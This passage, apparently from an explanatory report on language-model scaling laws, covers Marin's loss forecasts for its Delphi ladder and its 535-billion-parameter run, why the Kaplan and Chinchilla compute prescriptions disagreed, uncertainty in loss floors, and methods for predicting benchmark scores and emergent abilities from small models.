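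The difference between an error of 1% and one of 0.2% matters because, in the worked example, a developer would need about 70% more compute to lower the loss by 1% at the end of the curve. Hall gives 1% only as an upper limit, so the actual error may have been smaller.

Hall also estimates that the new recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe. On the illustrative curve, a gain of that size lowers the loss at 333 times C0 by about 0.06, which is fifteen times the 0.2% error. A forecast from the Delphi law of what Marin could achieve with 10^23 FLOPs a few months later would therefore have been wrong mainly because the recipe improved.

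In August 2026 Marin began training a much larger mixture of experts, with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the planned compute as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, 27 times that of the largest Delphi run. The team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, which together used about 1% of that compute.

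The ladder proved useful before the team had any forecast to check. During the small runs, the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters, became abnormally large. The team added a term to the training objective to keep the model's outputs from growing too large, which removed a fault that might have ruined the main run. Even a developer that doesn't need to know the final loss to three decimal places can use small models to find problems while they are still easy to fix.

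Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that Marin had published a prediction of the model's final score on Paloma. According to Li and Liu, the official scaling law has the form L = 1.5 + A · C^(−α), with the floor set at 1.5 in advance. The team could hardly have estimated the floor reliably along with A and α from only four models. But if the true floor is not 1.5, the fitted α will also be wrong.

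The team also fitted the law to the ladder at successive stages of training, so researchers could compare its predictions with the large model's loss before the run ended. Li and Liu did this at 14 points, up to about 15% of the way through. The official law's predictions were off by 0.058 on average, about 2.5% of the loss. This is a less direct test than comparing final losses, since the learning rate was still high and the loss had much further to fall. Still, it suggests that a ladder of four models may give less reliable forecasts than Delphi's 81 runs.

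Li and Liu had published no comparable forecast before the run started, but they recorded their own on 25 August and did not change it afterwards. They gave TabPFN the four small runs and the first 4% of the large one, and its average error at the same 14 points was 0.022. With only the small runs, its error was 0.079, worse than the official law's, so the improvement came from the early data from the large run. A developer can also use the start of a run to make a forecast, then stop the run early if the loss strays too far from it.

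Li and Liu forecast a final loss of 2.03, with a 90% range from 1.85 to 2.46. All 14 measurements fell within their forecast ranges, but a range this wide would hardly help a developer decide whether to pay for the run. In the worked example, it would cover every outcome from no improvement to a loss almost at the floor. Li and Liu settled some of their scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived, although they had already fixed the predictions.

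Marin finished the run on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. According to Dial's record, the team changed the mixture of training text during the run and lengthened the passages the model trains on from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Unless the forecast allowed for these changes in advance, a difference between the predicted and actual loss could come from the scaling law or from the changes, and Marin would have to repeat the run without them to separate the two effects.

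## Why have small models misled researchers about large ones?

Developers have to choose a recipe before they can forecast its loss, and they use small models for that too. One of the most important choices is how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI extrapolated the best division from small models and got it badly wrong, and several companies trained some of the largest models of the time on too little text.

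### How fast should a model grow?

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind repeated the exercise in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent for size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate.

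| Increase in compute | Prescription | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| 1,000 times | Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

If two developers start from the same small model and each increase compute a thousandfold, the one who follows the 2020 recommendation will have a model five times larger than the other's, trained on a fifth as much text.

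Most of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. They included OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and MT-NLG 530B from Microsoft and Nvidia. To see what this cost them, we can use the Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to 240 of DeepMind's runs, which they recovered from a published chart:

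L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The term with N (parameters) is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D (training tokens) is the loss from limited training text. The last two columns of the table give both losses for four models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
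| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Chinchilla is balanced, but limited text raises the loss of the other three much more than limited size does. According to the formula, a balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute and MT-NLG's with about a third. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to smaller models trained on DeepMind's own text.

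DeepMind tested the new prescription by training Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and a slightly different mixture of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that, because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test texts. But the gain on most benchmarks was large, and the smaller model took less compute to run. Developers now often go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter for that reason, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains. They accept a higher loss than their training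 budget could achieve in return for a smaller model.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed a contradiction in their own results. Their measurements of overfitting implied that training text should grow with compute as C^0.54, but their prescription increased it only as C^0.27. If both held, their scaling law would eventually predict a lower loss than the prescribed amount of text could support. They calculated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. MT-NLG 530B used about that much compute within two years. In hindsight, a simpler explanation of the contradiction is that the prescription provided too little text.

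### What went wrong in the small runs

The 2020 study had several faults that affected small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of its curve. Faults that raised every model's loss in the same proportion would have shifted the curve without changing its slope.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes of the discrepancy by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' study and correcting one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two text datasets. They started from the raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

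| Method, with each correction added in turn | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune other settings for each size | 0.50–0.52 |

The last layer of a language model converts its internal state into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. In the reproduction, the omission understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

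Undercounting the smaller model's parameters raises the exponent. Suppose the best model size really grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If a researcher counts only a fifth of the smaller model's parameters but all of the larger one's, size appears to grow 50-fold and compute 500-fold, so the exponent appears to be 0.63.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. These models had to keep training to finish the warm-up, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Larger models needed more text anyway, so the best amount of text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really does. Porian and colleagues fixed this by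 giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

Every model also used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens per training step. At that batch size, a small model with a small budget takes only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. When the team chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, the exponent fell to about 0.5.

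DeepMind's researchers had the right prescription but were wrong about why the 2020 study had erred. They attributed the error to its failure to match the learning rate's decay to the length of each run. Correcting this hardly changed the exponent, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.5 without any decay.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion about counting in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), without repeating the large experiments. The 2020 study also left the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of its parameter count. Embeddings roughly double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters but add only about 1% to one with 10 billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range, left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models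 with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

Researchers would not have seen these faults in the loss curve. Poor settings made the small models' losses too high, but the missing layer made their compute look too low. In the reproduction, the two errors almost cancelled, so the uncorrected curve of loss against compute nearly matched the fully corrected one. Errors in sensitivity and aerosol cooling offset each other in a similar way in some climate models.

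### Hundreds of attempts for a tiny model

Lourie and colleagues found evidence that small models need far more tuning than most researchers attempt. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best.

| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
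| 16 | Too much noise for a reliable fit |
| 64 | Clear law, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and about 73% with the larger one. Trying four settings at every size would usually make the curve too steep.

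Even a setting within 0.1 bits per character may not be good enough. In the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token averages 4.3 characters, so 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token. In the previous section's example, a developer had to increase compute a hundredfold to lower the loss by that much.

Further attempts at choosing hyperparameters also help less in small models. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error left after M random attempts shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. In their experiments, γ fell to about one as the models grew. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the error by about 68% if γ is 4 and by 99% if γ is 1. But researchers can make many more attempts with small models, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

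The team disagrees with the 2024 papers about counting parameters. It tried six ways of counting them, with and without the embeddings and the last layer, and every one produced a reasonable scaling law.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lourie and colleagues tested how well a law predicts the loss, while the 2024 papers examined how to divide compute between model size and training text. Learning-rate decay barely changed the best division in the 2024 reproduction, but it reduced the squared error of the loss predictions by 98% in the newer study. A developer can therefore predict the loss well while using a counting method that leads to a poor choice of model size.

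### The missing floor

Even after thorough tuning, the loss floor remains uncertain. Small models are far above the floor, so researchers have to estimate it from a slight bend in the curve. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at four model sizes up to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes because their estimated floors varied widely.

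Assumptions about the floor can affect which design a developer chooses. The team compared two places to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range. When the team allowed the two designs to have different floors, the extrapolation predicted that one would eventually do better. When the team assumed a common floor, the other stayed ahead. The team preferred the design that stayed ahead under a common floor, mainly because it was easier to tune and did better within the range of the experiments. Most developers now use that design.

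Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor. They knew the loss could not fall to zero, but they saw no sign of the curve levelling off. In the worked example, a formula with no floor that matches the curve at C0 and at a hundredth of C0 predicts a loss of 1.81 at 333 times C0, where the true value is 2.05.

Including a floor does not guarantee a good estimate of it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.69, but Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from the reconstructed data. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also made the exponents look far more certain than they were. The team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify such narrow confidence intervals.

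The original formula and the refitted one both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, which used almost 5,000 times as much compute, the original formula predicts 1.92 and the refitted one predicts 1.97. According to the refitted formula, a developer would need about ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach 1.92.

The original formula also gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the refitted one gives about 20. This error did little damage because DeepMind relied on two other methods that did not use the formula.

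### Two curves through the same points

A wrong floor can survive because the other fitted numbers compensate for it. Suppose a second developer believes that the floor in the worked example is 1.7 instead of 1.8. To match the original curve at C0, the developer needs an amplitude of 0.7 instead of 0.6. To match it at a hundredth of C0 as well, the exponent has to be about 0.134 instead of 0.15:

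L = 1.7 + 0.7 · (C/C0)^(−0.134)

| Compute relative to C0 | Loss with floor 1.8 | Loss with floor 1.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.997 | 2.997 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.648 | 2.653 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.225 | 2.214 | 0.5% |
| 333 | 2.051 | 2.022 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.904 | 2.4% |

Within the fitted range, the curves differ by at most about 0.005. Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of about 0.05 between runs of a model with 3 million parameters. With that much noise, a developer would need many repeated runs to tell the curves apart.

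At 333 times C0, the two curves differ by 1.4%. If the floor is really 1.8, the developer who expected 2.022 would need about 2.3 times the planned compute to reach that value. At 10,000 times C0, the minimum extrapolation in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, the developer would need about 12 times the planned compute. One extra run at 10 times C0 would help, since the curves already differ by 0.5% there. It would use about 3% as much compute as the run at 333 times C0.

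Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for such rival curves in four published ladders, including Delphi. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each ladder by the standard procedure, then searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well. For each ladder, they compared the curves that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the ladder, reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute on the higher curve as on the lower one.

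Those figures describe the most extreme pair of curves, and typical errors may be much smaller. Part of the spread also arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. Its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, which allowed many alternative curves that a better search would have ruled out. But better fitting does not always solve the problem. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that differed by a factor of about 75 in compute, even though both had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum.

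The algorithm can guarantee this because it searches all the allowed values of the fitted numbers. It divides them into boxes, calculates a limit on how good any fit inside each box could be, discards the boxes where no fit could be good enough and splits the rest. A developer can use it to report the full range of predictions from near-best fits instead of one curve. For a formula with three fitted numbers, each end of the range took less than a minute to calculate. The five-number formula on real ladders required too much computation at the precision needed, so nobody yet knows how much of the 14-to-146 spread would remain after perfect fitting.

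The algorithm also assumes that the developer has chosen the right formula. The formula in *Skaling* that links model size and training text has only one more fitted number than the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* fitted both formulas to its own small models and predicted three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest of these. The average error was 5.17% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.70% for the new one. On the seven largest Farseer runs, the errors were almost equal, at 2.46% and 2.31%.

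The two formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter also differ by a factor of about 100 at the compute used for leading models. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight bend in their results and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. The 2024 studies explained why the first two prescriptions disagreed, but did not test whether the second holds at today's scale.

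### Why some forecasts succeed

Many developers avoid part of this problem by forecasting something simpler. According to *Skaling*, leading laboratories usually fix the ratio of tokens to parameters and predict loss from compute alone, much as Marin did with Delphi. They therefore don't need the five-number formula, which can fit such different curves to the same runs.

Forecasts also do better when developers have tuned the small models well and do not extrapolate too far. Porian and colleagues found that a law with a floor extrapolated well when they tuned each size separately, while laws from their less carefully tuned runs did not. A new run with about three times the compute of their largest earlier budget matched the predicted loss. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. Lourie and colleagues' largest test model was eight times the size of the largest model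 in the fit, which means roughly 60 times the compute if training text grows in proportion to model size.

For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is also not very sensitive to model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but the refitted formula predicts a loss only 0.03 higher. A developer who trained a series of small models with Gopher's ratio of parameters to training data could have forecast Gopher's loss accurately and still used about twice the compute needed to reach it.

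## Does a good forecast of loss say what a model will be able to do?

A developer who forecast Gopher's loss correctly would not have known whether the model could add two numbers or answer an exam question. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and only a few of those tokens depend on any one skill. To forecast a skill, the developer has to predict the model's score on a benchmark, either from the forecast loss or directly from compute.

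### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding

OpenAI tried this with HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

E is the average over the problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive fitted numbers. The left side is zero for a model that solves every problem on every attempt and grows as the model fails more often, so it behaves like a loss with a minimum of zero. Suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 10% and k is 0.15. The left side is then 2.30, and with 1,000 times the compute it falls to 0.82, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 44%.

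This typical pass rate is a geometric mean, whereas the usual benchmark score is an ordinary average. If a model solves one problem on 90% of its attempts and another on 10%, its ordinary average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67.0%.

The smaller models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before training began. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and published a chart for only the third-easiest group. GPT-4's result on that chart lies close to the fitted line. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It gave no figures for the errors in these forecasts or in its forecast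 of the loss.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, estimating its pass rate takes a very large number of attempts, and if it never solves the problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is infinite. The forecast therefore covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally, and could not show whether GPT-4 would solve problems that no smaller model had solved.

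OpenAI also described a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The examples in the prompt show only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so a developer who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than the smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

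### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a contributor to the forum LessWrong forecast its score on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla had scored 67.6%. The contributor guessed GPT-4's training compute, used published scaling laws to estimate a loss of 1.87 from it, and predicted the score from a straight line fitted to the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models. The forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

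Whether that is a good forecast depends on the comparison. On the skill score that Hausfather's team used for climate projections, it gets 0.84 against a baseline of no change from GPT-3's 43.9%, but only 0.38 against the record at the time, 75.2%. A commenter on *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* pointed out that the forecast implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

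Part of the error came from the inputs. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's compute at about four times the contributor's guess, and the forecast assumed no important improvements in training methods. But the line from loss to score was also very steep. On that line, a score of 86.4% corresponds to a loss of about 1.85, so an error of roughly 1% in the loss corresponded to seven points on MMLU. Marin's loss forecast for its first mixture of experts was within 1%, which is very accurate for a loss, but on a line this steep it would still leave the score uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

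### All-or-nothing grading

Most benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* uses a simple mathematical model to show how this affects scores. A language model with a loss of ℓ on a token gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). The probability that it gets every token right in an answer of L tokens is then about p^L. This assumes that the tokens are independent, which isn't quite true.

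Consider a sum with a five-digit answer, where each digit is one token:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, but the score for complete answers hardly moves at first and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest model in the table would score exactly zero almost four times out of five, and a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero.

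Multiple-choice tests cause a similar problem. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every other option. The probability it gives the right option can rise for a long time without improving its score, as long as one wrong option is still more probable.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers noticed such jumps before they agreed on the cause. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argues that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOPs did no better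 than guessing.

Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading, as one of their examples shows. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a model can tell apart a word's meanings in context. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change of design, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

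Schaeffer and his co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from grading. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict grading but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the examples, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of the 39 main measures, neither of which allows partial credit. The team also produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

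Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved among small models while the score stayed flat. But they added that this improvement did not indicate at what scale the score would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer's work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Some abilities still appear suddenly when tests are scored with partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, the GSM8K test of school mathematics and two similar Chinese benchmarks, the models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and one of the Chinese tests, the researchers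 also recorded the probability that the models gave to the right option, which allows partial credit. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du's team also used the Brier score, a measure of squared error. The jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer's team used it on BIG-Bench tasks. On MMLU, the score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without knowing any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that confidently picks options at random scores worse, so it can improve just by becoming less confident. Until the threshold, the models in Du's study did no better than 0.75. A smooth curve on one measure therefore doesn't prove that a skill is growing.

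*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem with a threshold that follows from the design. A model can solve the problem only if it has enough layers, and the number needed depends on the problem's difficulty. Nobody knows how many useful skills have a threshold like this.

Schaeffer's explanation accounts well for the jump in arithmetic and probably for many others. The warning from Wei's team still holds, because a user needs the whole sum to be right, and a smooth curve for wrong digits helps only if the forecaster knows how to convert it into the share of sums that are entirely right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another. For a forecaster, it matters more whether anything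 measurable in small models changes before the score does.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Du's team also found that two models with the same loss had the same abilities, whatever their size. They compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks, testing each one about every 43 billion tokens of training. On a plot of score against loss, the three models' points fell on one curve. Another 28 smaller models gave similar results. A developer with such a curve could in principle convert a forecast loss into a forecast score. However, if all the small models still have losses above the threshold of 2.2, the curve lacks the part needed for this.

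But Du and colleagues used the same training text, basic design and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) throughout. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which of these matter by comparing groups of models that differed in one respect. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different stages of training. For each group, they plotted the loss on ordinary text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

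| What differed | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|
| Training text | Large |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Design (such as Llama or Mamba) | Slight |
| Model size, passage length, optimizer settings | Little or none |

Llama and Mamba process text in very different ways, yet swapping one for the other made surprisingly little difference. The study measured loss on the answers rather than benchmark scores, which avoids the problems of grading but doesn't test how that loss translates into scores.

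The training text matters because two models with the same overall loss can differ on particular subjects. Suppose the test text is 90% prose and 10% mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.0 on both. Another, trained on little mathematics, has a loss of 1.9 on prose and 2.9 on mathematics. Both average 2.0, but on a five-token mathematical answer, the first model is about 90 times as likely to get every token right (e^(−10) against e^(−14.5)).

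A developer who changes the mix of training text therefore can't rely on the old relationship between loss and ability, even if the new loss forecast is accurate.

### How many benchmarks are predictable?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often the link between loss and score is simple enough to extrapolate. They took the results of an earlier project that had tested language models on 46 tasks. For each task, they asked whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

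score = a · e^(c · loss) + b

Scores improved predictably with the loss on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On some of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, they were too noisy or showed no trend, and on a few they jumped suddenly.

Some of these 61% of skills may still be possible to forecast. Scores on a breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve that a different formula could extend, and a longer test could reduce the noise. The team trained no models itself and warned that the two projects it relied on might share biases. It also suggested that forecasting scores might become routine as methods improve, as happened with training neural networks, which was once notoriously hard.

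Its other comparisons are harder to dismiss because they show that the trend can depend on seemingly unimportant decisions. Ten tasks appeared in both projects. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The team excluded another test, SIQA, because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

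The text researchers use to measure loss also matters. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a reading test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

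### Forecasting scores without the loss

A forecast that goes through the loss has two chances to go wrong, once in predicting the loss and again in converting it to a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the accuracy corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) ÷ 75, or 20%. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms.

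The formula also produces the S-shape that makes gains in scores look sudden. Suppose Q is 20% at some level of compute and α is 0.25. With 100 times less compute, Q is 0.6%, and with 10 times less, it is 6%. With 10, 100 and 1,000 times more compute, Q is 40%, 60% and 75%.

The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, while the error on HumanEval was 1.7 points. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two methods that predicted loss first had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

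These results conflict less with the 39% figure than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excluded the flat part of the curve. They also kept the training mixture fixed. When they trained similar models only on web text, scores on general benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 or more in OpenAI's coding forecast.

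Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked on a project that forecast scores with a small neural network instead of a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, which was trained on 9,504 accuracy histories from the models in *DataDecide*, covering 66 tasks. To make a forecast, the network uses a new model's scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens in 256,000 words of text. These probabilities contain information that the average loss discards, such as whether an improvement comes from a few tokens or many.

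After seeing the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard S-shaped curve based on loss was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. The network's prediction ranges were also realistic, since 77.6% of the results fell within ranges meant to contain 80%. But the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, so a developer would have to spend a fifth of the training budget before getting this forecast.

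### Giving small models hints

Neither method solves the problem of small models that score near zero. Two scores near zero are consistent with almost any later rise. In a test in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a standard curve fitted to two small versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, predicted that the version with 32 billion parameters would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

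The team makes the test easier until small models can score on it, by giving the model part of each question's worked solution. The hint is either the first part of the solution or all of it with some words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0, the original test, to 1, the whole solution. On GSM8K, Delphi models without hints stayed near zero until about 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7%.

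Next, the team tests every small model at every hint level and fits one formula to all the scores. In simplified form it is

score = σ(β1 · C + β2 · H + β3)

where C is the logarithm of training compute and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The full formula also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. The table gives an invented example with β1 = 2, β2 = 6 and β3 = −47.

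| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A developer who has trained only the two smaller models can measure the first two rows. Comparing models at the same hint level shows how much compute helps, and comparing hint levels for the same model shows how much hints help. In this example, giving the whole solution helps as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. To forecast the large model, the developer enters its compute and sets H to zero. This works only if the trade-off between hints and compute stays the same beyond the fitted range.

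The longest extrapolation on Delphi needed a stronger kind of hint, because models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the full solution. The team instead gave the solution to a more capable teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each step, they combined the teacher's next-token predictions with the small model's, giving the teacher more weight as the hint level rose.

Using models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, this method forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23-FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. The smaller models scored 2% or less, so this method predicted almost 90% of the rise in score and the standard curve only about half. The loss forecast in the earlier worked example, which had a 0.2% error, predicted 99% of the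 change in loss, so by this measure the best score forecast is still much less accurate than the best loss forecast.

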